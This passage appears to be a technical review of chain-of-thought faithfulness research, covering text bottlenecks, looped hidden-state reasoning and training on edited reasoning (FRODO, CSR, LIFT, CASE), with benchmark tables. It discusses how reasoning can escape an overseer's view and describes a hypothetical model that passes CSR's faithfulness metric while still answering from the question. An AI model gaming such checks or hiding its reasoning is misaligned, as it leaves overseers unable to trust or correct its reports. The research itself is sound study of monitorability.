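The reasoning text can satisfy sufficiency without containing any steps, by copying the question. "3 boxes of 12 pencils, 10 given away" is short and contains no reasoning, but a capable reader can work out 26 from it. The reader has no direct access to the original question, but still receives its content through the text. A cap of 150 tokens doesn't prevent this, because a problem like the one about the frogs has only 33 words.

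In the Wikipedia runs, the trained model was given a passage about cell death and wrote a section headed "Compressed text" that almost repeated the passage, including the unfinished word at the end. This was a reasonable response to a prompt for compression, and it helped the predictor continue the article, but the text was a copy of the input rather than a record of thinking. On addition, the small models had to write out the steps because they couldn't get the answers without them. A stronger predictor would need less written down, so the same training might produce reasoning that explains less.

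The method also takes a lot of compute. A language model can normally learn from every token of a document in parallel, but here it has to generate reasoning one token at a time before each prediction. Viteri and colleagues write that the gain in interpretability or prediction would have to be high to justify the extra compute.

### Carrying text from chunk to chunk

The general definition of a Markovian language model covers conversations and tasks of any length, where the written state is the only memory from one step to the next. Viteri and colleagues tested only single questions. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) carry text from step to step through long reasoning, but their purpose is to save computation.

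Each new token in an ordinary model attends to all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the computation spent on attention. Their method, Delethink, splits the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the software deletes the context and builds a new one from three pieces of text:

- the whole question, including any instructions and earlier conversation
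- the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, because they may contain a plan
- the last 4,000 or so tokens of the previous chunk.

The model then writes another 4,000 tokens. With five chunks, it can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. Between chunks, the software also clears the stored hidden states, and the model processes the carried text from scratch, so anything it worked out earlier is lost unless it appears in one of those three pieces.

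This design places a text bottleneck between parts of the reasoning, but the final chunk still contains the question, so the model can answer from the question without relying on the reasoning. "Markovian" therefore describes a weaker constraint here than in Viteri and colleagues' work, although both designs discard hidden states.

During reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and the model has to learn to write what it will need later near the end of each chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on competition mathematics, with a limit of 24,000 tokens. On three sets of competition problems, it matched or beat the same model trained with its full reasoning in view. It did about as well as that model on science questions and programming. When they allowed more tokens than in training, the chunked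 model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary one levelled off at its training limit. A further run with a limit of 96,000 tokens reached 49% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using an average of 36,000 tokens per solution.

The savings depend heavily on length.

| | Full reasoning in view | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| One training step, 24,000-token limit | 248.5 seconds | 215 seconds |
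| Generating the reasoning in that step | 170 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Updating the model in that step | 70 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Estimated training cost at about 94,000 tokens on average | 27 H100-months | 7 H100-months |

An H100-month is one month on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Below 32,000 tokens, the chunked method can need more computation because the model processes each carried token twice. At a million tokens, it needs one-seventeenth as much.

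These results are relevant to text bottlenecks in general because they suggest that a model can lose its old hidden states with little harm if it keeps enough text. Large models could do this without being trained to. The openly available GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 graduate-level science questions with 16,000-token chunks, compared with 159 when it kept everything, and did somewhat worse with 8,000-token chunks. The small model lost little accuracy when trained with 4,000-token chunks but did clearly worse with 2,000-token chunks.

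However, 4,000 tokens is a large carry-over, equal to about ten textbook pages and far more than the 150 tokens in Viteri and colleagues' experiments. Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task that would make the method fail and chose crosswords, since a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. The chunked models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 puzzles but worse on 14 × 14 puzzles, because more of the grid fell outside the carried text.

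Alternatively, the model can write a summary at each boundary and continue from that. The earlier system InftyThink learned to do this by imitating prepared examples. *InftyThink+* (2026) extends the approach with reinforcement learning and compares it with Delethink. An overseer could read a summary more quickly than the last 4,000 tokens of unfinished work, but the model would have more freedom over what to leave out.

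### Reasoning in hidden states instead

Each token of text can carry only a little information. Zhu and colleagues' models choose each token from a vocabulary of 49,152, so one token can carry at most log2(49,152), or about 15.6 bits. The hidden state used to choose it is a list of 2,048 numbers. A model that passed those numbers directly from one step of reasoning to the next could carry much more information, and several groups have tried to build one.

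Ouro, developed by Zhu and colleagues, is a family of looped language models. An ordinary model passes its hidden states through a stack of layers once before predicting a token. Ouro passes them through the same stack up to four times before each prediction, so it can work on a problem for longer without writing anything. After each loop, a small added component called the exit gate estimates whether another would be worthwhile. The researchers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and compared them with ordinary models, including the Qwen3 family.

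| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes a model perform like an ordinary one two to three times its size. Looping saves parameters and memory rather than computation, because four loops take about four times as much computation per token as one. The models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included many worked solutions, which may explain part of its very large lead on MATH500.

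Controlled experiments on small models separate looping from these other differences. In one, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. On the hardest expressions, with up to 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model was right 34.8% of the time. A 3-layer model that looped four times, which does the same amount of computation, was right 92.2% of the time. A 6-layer model that looped twice scored only 35.1%, so looping doesn't guarantee a benefit. Looping also helped models combine facts they already had, but it didn't help them store more. They held about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without it.

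This is the best available hint of what may be lost by reasoning only in text, but it is indirect. The ordinary models in the arithmetic experiment couldn't write steps either, so it doesn't show that looping beats writing. Zhu and colleagues compare the two only in theory, using the problem of whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Their looped construction combines all the known paths at once, so each loop doubles the length of path it can detect. About ten loops are enough for a path of 1,000 links, because 2^10 = 1,024. In general, the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the distance between the two connected points that are farthest apart, while the number of steps in the known written method grows with n^2. The construction is much simpler than a real language model. Each loop also does many computations in parallel, so looping takes fewer consecutive steps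 but not necessarily less total computation.

Looped models still benefit from written reasoning. The strongest Ouro versions, called Ouro-Thinking, learned from 8.3 million further examples, many of them written reasoning, and they use text as well as loops. The 1.4-billion version scored 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 61.3% for Qwen3 4B. The 2.6-billion version scored 64.7%, well below Qwen3 8B's 73.0%, but was slightly ahead on a set of olympiad problems (76.4% against 75.3%). Two attempts at reinforcement learning brought no significant improvement. One difficulty was that the standard software for fast text generation is designed for models in which every token passes through the same number of layers.

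Adding loops can also hurt performance. The 2.6-billion-parameter Thinking model's score on the olympiad problems fell from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight, which was more loops than it was trained with.

Zhu and colleagues argue that looping is better for faithfulness because the hidden states produce the answer, while written reasoning may only justify an answer the model has already chosen. They support this by having the 1.4-billion-parameter model judge whether 1,000 pairs of questions had the same meaning, and reading out its provisional answer after each loop. The answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 pairs, so the later loops were changing the decision.

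But this is true of computation inside any model, and it doesn't give an overseer anything to read or edit. The researchers acknowledge that they could not intervene on the hidden reasoning, so they observed the provisional answers instead of testing causal dependence. Those answers also predict the final one poorly, since on a yes-or-no task they agreed with it on 36% of pairs, which is less than tossing a coin would usually give. Yet Zhu and colleagues also propose screening the output of early loops for safety because, they say, it matches the final output well.

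Looping and text bottlenecks could in principle be combined. If a looped model answered from the reasoning text alone, the question could still affect the answer only through that text. But the text would have to explain less, because the loops let the model do more computation without writing it down. For example, a model that can evaluate a 24-operation expression without writing any steps could satisfy the bottleneck by copying the expression into its reasoning text.

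## Training on edited reasoning: FRODO, CSR and LIFT

FRODO, CSR and LIFT change a step in the reasoning during training and teach the model to change its answer as well. They keep the question, which Viteri and colleagues delete to make the answer depend on the reasoning. The model therefore has all the information it would normally have, but it can still answer directly from the question without using the reasoning.

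### One question, two pieces of reasoning

The pencil sum can supply a pair of training examples with the same question, about 3 boxes of 12 pencils with 10 given away.

- After "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26", the target answer is 26.
- After "3 x 12 = 38. 38 - 10 = 28", the target answer is 28.

Writing r for the first piece of reasoning and r' for the second, the loss on the pair is

-ln p(26 | q, r) - ln p(28 | q, r').

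A model that ignores the reasoning gives the same probabilities both times, because q is the same. Its lowest possible loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of one half. A model that takes its answer from the reasoning can bring the loss close to zero. If training used only the first example, both models could reach zero.

The model can get both answers right by copying the last number, so the pair doesn't teach it to use every step. The three methods use different edits and targets, as this table shows for the pencil sum.

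| Method | Edited reasoning | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| FRODO | "3 x 12 = 38. 38 - 10 = 28" | Answering 28 |
| CSR | "3 x 12 = 36. 36 + 10 = 26" | Any shift away from 26 |
| LIFT | "7 x 9 = 63", after which the model writes the rest itself | Carrying on from the new step, for example with "63 - 10 = 53" |

### FRODO

Paul and colleagues proposed the FRODO training method in 2024, after finding that altering a model's reasoning often didn't change its answer. FRODO uses two small models. The inference module reads the question and writes the reasoning, and the reasoning module reads both and gives the answer.

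GPT-3 wrote the training data, which included correct reasoning for each question and two kinds of bad reasoning, one leading to a different answer and the other irrelevant. The researchers first fine-tuned the inference module on the reasoning, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The correct reasoning was always the preferred text.

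The reasoning module learns from correct reasoning r with its answer a, and from counterfactual reasoning r' with its answer a'. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

1. -ln p(a | q, r), which rewards the right answer after the correct reasoning
2. -ln p(a' | q, r'), which rewards the other answer after the counterfactual reasoning
3. max(0, 1 - [h(a | q, r) - h(a | q, r')]), where h is the raw score the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities.

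The third term is zero when the right answer scores at least 1 higher after the correct reasoning than after the counterfactual reasoning. If the two scores are 5 and 4.5, the term is 0.5. The paper prints the difference with a plus sign, presumably a misprint, since that would reward the opposite behaviour.

FRODO therefore trains the first model to avoid bad reasoning and the second to follow whatever reasoning it is given, even if that reasoning is bad. This division is sensible because a second model trained this way needs a first model that makes few mistakes.

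Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of two-model system. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary fine-tuning first. QuaRel contains questions about how one quantity changes with another, QASC contains science questions that require combining facts, and T5 is a family of small models from Google.

| Base model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
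|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million parameters | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
| T5, 3 billion | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

FRODO raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, although it loses accuracy in the test by Wang, Yao and colleagues described in the next section. The gain in dependence was smaller. Paul and colleagues measured the controlled indirect effect, which is the fall in accuracy when they swapped in reasoning written for a different question. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, this effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel. Some of that increase may come from higher accuracy, since a model that gets more questions right with good reasoning can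 lose more points when that reasoning is replaced.

The second loss term accounts for most of the change. Without it, the effect was 34.6 points on StrategyQA and 28.7 on QuaRel, which is slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Paul and colleagues also noticed that the reasoning in their multiple-choice training data often contained the answer, and that models trained with ordinary fine-tuning learned to copy it. Copying makes the answer depend on one phrase in the reasoning, which is a weak form of the dependence FRODO is meant to produce.

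### CSR

FRODO needs another language model to write counterfactual reasoning for each question. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, edit the reasoning with less computation. In the simplest version of their method, counterfactual sensitivity regularisation (CSR), a program finds an operator in the model's reasoning and swaps it for its opposite. Plus becomes minus, "is" becomes "is not", and in a planning puzzle "pick up" becomes "put down". The program changes nothing else, so "36 - 10 = 26" becomes "36 + 10 = 26".

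The model then produces probabilities for its answer twice, once after the original reasoning and once after the edited version. The training loss is

loss = -ln p(a | q, r) - λ KL( p(· | q, r) || p(· | q, r') ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities and λ is usually 0.5. Suppose that the model gives 26 a probability of 0.9 and 46 a probability of 0.1. If the edit changes nothing, the divergence is 0 and the model gets no reduction in its loss. If the edit reverses the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76, and the loss falls by 0.88.

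This loss rewards the model for moving away from 26, whether to 46, to 7 or to an even spread over many answers. Unlike FRODO's second term, it has no target for the edited case.

A more elaborate version replaces random swaps with a small trained model, the editor. The editor earns a reward for short edits that make valid reasoning invalid and change the answer probabilities a lot. A separate checking program, the verifier, judges validity, and the edits vary by task:

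- On HotpotQA, the editor might replace the person or place that links two documents.
- On ProofWriter, it might reverse a rule, and a small logic engine checks whether the proof still works.
- On MBPP, a set of simple Python programming problems, it might change "<" to "<=". The edit counts only if the program then fails at least one of its tests.

Shihab and colleagues measured the results with counterfactual outcome sensitivity (COS), the percentage of correctly answered questions on which an edit to the reasoning changes the answer.

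| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR with random swaps | CSR with the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter | 19.8 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | 18.5 | 56.7 | 79.2 |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5% on GSM8K and from 78.1% to 77.2% on HotpotQA, with Llama 2 13B as the base model. Applying the penalty throughout training nearly doubled the computation. Starting it later and applying it only to the last operations in the reasoning cut the extra computation to about 9%, with almost the same sensitivity.

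A stronger penalty did not help. With λ at 0.1, COS on GSM8K was 45.2% and accuracy was 81.1%. With λ at 1.0, COS was 78.9%, lower than at the usual setting, and accuracy fell to 76.8%. The divergence has no upper limit, so when λ is large, the penalty can outweigh the goal of answering correctly.

### The reported gain of up to 70 points

The abstract reports that CSR improves faithfulness, measured by COS, by up to 70 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning and process supervision, in which people supply correct reasoning steps to train on. The largest gain in the main results was 67.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, on GSM8K, where COS rose from 21.3% to 88.6%. Process supervision reached 55.7%, so CSR's advantage over it was 32.9 points. In the experiments with the editor, the largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 62.7 points.

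Shihab and colleagues describe COS as measuring the effect of the same type of intervention that CSR uses in training. The CSR loss rewards the model for changing its answer when an operator in the reasoning is edited, and COS counts those changes. The comparison models had never trained on edited reasoning, so some of the gap comes from CSR's training on the type of edit that COS tests.

COS also counts any change of answer as a success, so a model that learned to answer 0 whenever the arithmetic looked wrong would score 100%. Shihab and colleagues tested whether the model also changes its answer when the reasoning is only paraphrased. On GSM8K, the answer stayed the same 92.5% of the time with CSR, up from 78.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. CSR therefore didn't make the model more sensitive to wording, but this check doesn't establish that the model's new answers followed from the edited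 text.

The exact figures may not be fully reliable. Random swaps produced a COS of 88.6% on GSM8K in one set of experiments and 61.2% in another, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The accuracies are also surprisingly high. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, scored 81.3% on GSM8K, while the base version of the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.2% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems would explain some of that, but probably not all.

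### LIFT

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use edits to choose training examples. They score each step of a model's reasoning by how much the right answer's probability falls when they replace that step:

score = log p(a | q, r) - log p(a | q, edited r).

The edited reasoning keeps the steps before the replaced one, and the model rewrites everything after it. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the original reasoning and 0.3 with the edited reasoning, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the right answer is just as likely without the original step.

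The replacements come from about 350,000 facts. Roughly 250,000 are statements from the Wikidata database, such as which city is a country's capital, and the rest are simple sums. A program turns each fact into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the facts by meaning into 5,000 clusters. It can then replace a step with a fact of the same kind that is irrelevant to the question, such as a sum with another sum or a statement about geography with another. The model being trained rewrites the new fact in the style of the original step so that a change of tone doesn't reveal the edit.

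Swaroop and colleagues fine-tune on about 1,000 of the high-scoring cases in which the replacement disrupted the reasoning. Each training text contains the replaced step and the model's own continuation from it, so the model is trained to stay consistent with earlier text even when that text is wrong. A second term in the loss rewards the correct answer, and a weight sets the balance between the two terms.

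The tests used Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, SVAMP and StrategyQA. The baseline for each model was a copy fine-tuned only for accuracy. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B, with the baseline first.

| Test | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a step, then rewrite the rest | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.58 |
| Replace a step, keep the rest | 0.30 → 0.71 | 0.37 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
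| Remove a step and everything after it | 2.54 → 3.87 | 1.54 → 3.16 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

A score of 1.12 means the probability of the right answer typically fell to about a third of its original value. The baseline's score of 0.59 corresponds to a fall to a little over half. The last two rows are useful because LIFT doesn't train for either test, and truncation doesn't involve replacement facts. On StrategyQA, the gain was much smaller when the later steps stayed in place (0.05 to 0.12), which suggests those steps still contained enough information to determine most answers.

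LIFT takes more compute than CSR because reasoning with ten steps requires ten new continuations and ten further runs for scoring. Producing the training examples for the two larger models took about 24 hours on one high-end chip, while fine-tuning took only ten minutes.

Swaroop and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the facts that raves are upbeat and that funerals are sombre and don't involve dancing. The original Qwen3-4B wrote four steps and answered correctly, and replacing any one of them had no effect. After LIFT, the model wrote three steps, each with a score of about 3, meaning that replacing any one of them cut the probability of the right answer to about a twentieth of its original value.

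The researchers take this as a sign that the steps now determine the answer. The steps do have a causal effect, but it is odd that one irrelevant sentence can overturn a conclusion that the question makes obvious. A careful reader would ignore the sentence and still answer correctly.

### Edits unlike those in training

All three methods train the factor p(a | q, r), so the answer can still depend directly on q. Training on edited reasoning can bring this factor closer to p(a | r) for the kinds of text in the training set, but the model's structure does not require this for other text. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call reliance on the direct path from q to the answer a prompt-to-answer shortcut.

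A model could even satisfy CSR's loss while answering from the question. It would check the reasoning for broken arithmetic, answer from the question if it found none, and give a different answer if it found any. Every operator swap would change its answer, so its COS would be perfect, but it would use unedited reasoning only to check that nothing looked wrong.

Shihab and colleagues offer a theorem that CSR makes a model rely on its reasoning instead of shortcuts, given a strong enough penalty and edits to most of the operators. The proof doesn't rule out the strategy above. One of its steps is that the penalty has no gradient with respect to the shortcut, because editing the reasoning doesn't change the shortcut, so the penalty does nothing to weaken it. They also describe their theory as a guide and not a formal guarantee. When they sorted 2,847 failures by cause, reliance on shortcuts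 was the most common, at 32.1%.

The best evidence that CSR generalizes comes from testing the model on a type of edit it was not trained on. The last two columns give COS in percent.

| Task | Edits in training | Edits in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic signs | Comparison signs | 12.3 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic signs | "All" and "some" | 8.7 | 64.2 |
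| HotpotQA | Names | "Before" and "after" | 15.6 | 76.8 |
| HotpotQA | Names | Words for causes | 18.2 | 73.5 |

These scores are 8 to 21 points below those for the trained kinds of edit, but far above those from ordinary fine-tuning. The model evidently learned more than how to react to particular symbols. But it still ignored about a quarter to a third of the new edits, which would be a serious failure rate for an overseer relying on edits to steer it.

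Moving to a different task reduced the effect much more. A model trained on GSM8K had a COS of 49.3% on SVAMP, which is also simple arithmetic, compared with 28.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the four such transfers that Shihab and colleagues tried, COS rose by 17 to 21 points but was never much above 50%. Training on open-ended questions also worked less well. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries that the model answers using retrieved passages, COS rose from 18.3% to 34.9%.

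Some steps also get more training than others. In mathematics problems, 72% of the editor's changes were in the last 30% of the reasoning, where an error affects the answer most directly. CSR was less effective on reasoning of more than eight steps, where a single early swap often failed to invalidate the whole chain of reasoning. An overseer who corrects the first line of a long solution therefore relies on the part of the text with the weakest training.

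### Following mistakes

A model should sometimes ignore an altered step. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning for grade-school mathematics, it often judged the steps to be wrong and then wrote correct ones. Most users would consider this good mathematics, but it scores as low dependence on the reasoning under their measure.

Training on edited reasoning discourages this behaviour. On the edited pencil sum, FRODO rewards the model for answering 28, even though the question gives 3 boxes of 12, which make 36. CSR penalises the model for keeping the correct answer after a sign error. LIFT leaves out cases in which the model recovered from the replacement, so its training examples include disruptions but no recoveries. A model trained in these ways learns to carry on from an accidental error such as "3 x 12 = 38" instead of correcting it.

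In one of Shihab and colleagues' examples, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The researchers changed the last line of the reasoning from "20 - 8 = 12" to "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answered 12, which they call unfaithful. The CSR model answered 28, which would leave Jessie with more money than she started with. That answer followed the altered sign but fit neither the question nor the 12 printed in the same line. The ordinary model may have copied its 12 from that line, so it is at least debatable whether it was the less faithful of the two.

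CSR's small accuracy losses suggest that the damage was limited on ordinary problems. If the fine-tuned model had often silently corrected its own mistakes, and CSR had removed that ability, accuracy on GSM8K should have fallen by more than 0.8 points. But models of this size may seldom correct their mistakes, so removing the ability would barely affect their accuracy. A stronger model such as GPT-4 could lose more.

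Voting over several solutions seems to make up for some of the loss. When Shihab and colleagues had each model solve every GSM8K problem several times and took the most common answer, the CSR model's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.7% and the ordinary model's from 81.3% to 84.1%. A plausible explanation is that a model that follows its own steps makes different mistakes on different attempts, which the vote filters out.

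LIFT's results are more worrying. Swaroop and colleagues report that accuracy was comparable to the baseline's at their default setting, although Mistral 7B scored 41% on GSM8K against the baseline's 50%. They also give GSM8K figures for each model trained with no reward for the correct answer, which give some idea of what training on disrupted reasoning does by itself.

| Model | Score, no answer reward | Accuracy | Score, default setting | Accuracy |
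|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.29 | 24% | 1.72 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.14 | 39% | 1.33 | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.40 | 77% | 1.12 | 90% |

When Qwen3-8B was trained without the answer reward, its reasoning had more than twice as much influence on its answers, but it got fewer than half as many problems right. We would expect this if the model had learned to follow its mistakes, but training on a thousand pieces of wrong reasoning could also have made it write more wrong reasoning. We could distinguish the two explanations by inserting the model's own mistakes into its reasoning, both before and after training, and counting how often it still reaches the right answer.

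A model can become more dependent on its reasoning without this loss. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on automatically generated puzzles. Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy but didn't reliably make the reasoning more important to the answer, or sufficient for a separate verifier to reach the answer. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both and matched the accuracy of rewarding correct answers alone. In some cases, a little fine-tuning on written reasoning before the reinforcement learning also remedied low scores on the two properties.

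The conflict is also less severe if the model writes its corrections down. Suppose it reads "3 x 12 = 38", writes "That should be 36, and 36 - 10 = 26", and answers 26. The answer still depends on the written reasoning, because an overseer could edit the correction and change the result. Only a silent correction bypasses the text. CSR and FRODO can't distinguish written corrections from silent ones, because the model has to answer immediately after the edited reasoning. LIFT lets the model continue writing, but if a written correction restores the right answer, the step gets a low score and the example is left out of the training set.

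## CASE: blocking the answer's attention to the question

A model trained with FRODO, CSR or LIFT can still answer directly from the question. Wang and colleagues published CASE (causal alignment and structural enforcement) in July 2026. It also trains the model on edited reasoning, but adds a mask that stops the answer from attending directly to the question. The model still reads the question while it writes its reasoning.

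The mask acts on attention. When a model computes a token's hidden states, attention assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box* that attention is the only operation in the model that moves information between token positions.

### Four training sets

CASE fine-tunes a model on four versions of each problem. For the pencil sum, they would look like this.

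| Set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Loss applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 boxes of 12, 10 given away | 3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26 | 26 | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | The same | 3 x 12 = 38. 38 - 10 = 28 | 28 | Answer |
| Misleading question | The same, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 30." | 3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26 | 26 | Answer |
| Empty question | None | 3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26 | 26 | Answer |

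Write r' and a' for the counterfactual reasoning and its answer, q' for the misleading question, and ∅ for the empty one. The total loss is

-ln p(r | q) - ln p(a | q, r) - ln p(a' | q, r') - ln p(a | q', r) - ln p(a | ∅, r).

The first two terms are ordinary fine-tuning. The third, like FRODO's second term, changes the reasoning and the answer while keeping the question the same. The fourth reverses this by changing the question and keeping the answer. The last trains the model to answer from the reasoning alone, as Viteri and colleagues do.

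In the last three sets the loss covers only the answer, because these sets are meant to teach the model to use reasoning, not to write it. If the loss also covered the reasoning, the second set would teach the model to write "3 x 12 = 38", and the fourth would teach it to write about pencils when nobody had asked. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss avoids a risk in LIFT, which trains models to produce continuations of disrupted reasoning. It also means that CASE teaches the model only that the professor's opinion shouldn't change the answer once the model has sound reasoning. CASE doesn't train the model to keep the opinion out of its reasoning or to mention it.

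Wang and colleagues relate three of the terms to measures of information. For the empty-question set, for example,

I(r; a) ≥ H(a) + E[ln p(a | ∅, r)],

where I(r; a) is the information that the reasoning gives about the answer and H(a) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the reasoning. Lowering the loss raises the right-hand side, and so the minimum amount of information the reasoning must carry. The argument for the misleading-question set is looser. It bounds the question's remaining influence by how much the answer probabilities differ between any two questions that could go with the same reasoning, but the training uses only one kind of change, the sentence about the professor.

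DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning. The researchers kept the original examples only if their answers were right. They also gave GPT-5.5 the question and reasoning from samples of the first two sets, and it reached the intended answer at least 99% of the time.

### The mask

Attention turns a raw score s_ij, for token i looking back at token j, into a weight:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

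When token i belongs to the answer and token j to the question, CASE sets s_ij to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Suppose an answer token gives a score of 2 to a question token and scores of 1 and 0 to two reasoning tokens. The weights would normally be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the mask they are 0, 0.73 and 0.27, so all the attention goes to the reasoning tokens.

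The mask applies only while the model writes its answer and needs no second model. On one A100 chip, Llama 3.1 8B took 4.55 seconds per question with CASE, 3.14 seconds without it, and 13.71 seconds with FRODO's two models.

### Results

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA, and LogiQA (logical reasoning about short passages). For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the method with the untreated model, FRODO and two other fine-tuning methods.

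CASE averaged 74.88% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for the untreated models and 74.80% for the most accurate of four alternatives in each setting. CASE's lead over the best alternatives is negligible, but matching them is a demanding standard because the best one is chosen separately for each setting.

FRODO did much worse here than in its own paper. On ARC-Easy, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 92.2% to 81.4%. Accuracy fell in six of the 12 settings and rose in the other six. Paul and colleagues had compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning of the same two-model system. Wang and colleagues compared it with assistant models that could already answer most of the science questions, so training had less room to raise accuracy and more room to lower it.

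The researchers measured faithfulness with four scores between 0 and 1: the filler test, the truncation test (which they call early answering, and average over cuts after each sentence), and the controlled indirect and direct effects. All four are based on how often the answer changes, whereas Paul and colleagues measured the two effects as lost accuracy. A low direct effect is good, so the combined score uses 1 minus that number and takes the geometric mean of all four. For Llama on ARC-Easy with CASE, this gives

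(0.636 × 0.281 × 0.976 × 0.998)^(1/4) = 0.646.

CASE had the highest combined score in all 12 settings, with an average relative gain of 37% over the best alternative in each. For Qwen, the gain was 66% on ARC-Challenge (0.369 to 0.611) but only 8% on LogiQA (0.657 to 0.708).

### Which half does the work

The researchers also ran the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama on ARC-Easy.

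| | Accuracy (%) | Filler | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.2 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4 | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The mask accounts for nearly all of the gain in the combined score. Most of that gain comes from the filler and early-answering scores, which may not mean much for a model that can't see the question. The mask alone also raised the combined score in all 12 settings, from an average of 0.46 to 0.65, while training alone lowered it in seven.

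Training mostly improved accuracy. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 74.9% with training alone, 69.4% with the mask alone, and 74.9% with both, so the mask barely lowers a trained model's accuracy.

Training on edited reasoning can lower a model's score for dependence on reasoning. On the filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, Qwen's score on ARC-Easy fell from 0.542 to 0.044, and the trained model gave the same answer without its reasoning 96% of the time. The training sets contain wrong reasoning but never missing reasoning, so they don't teach the model how to respond to dots. Training did raise the indirect effect in all 12 settings, but that test uses counterfactual reasoning written with the same prompt as the training set.

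Most of the method's success on new datasets also comes from the mask. When the researchers trained Llama on StrategyQA and tested it on ARC-Easy, its combined score was 0.614, slightly below the 0.627 it reached with the mask and no training. The other two models scored somewhat higher after training than with the mask alone. The three rival fine-tuning methods, which have no mask, did no better on average than the untreated models when tested on a different dataset.

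### What the hidden states still carry

The mask blocks attention from the answer to the question, but the hidden states at the reasoning tokens were formed while the question was visible. Write h for those states. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the mask,

p(a | q, h) = p(a | h).

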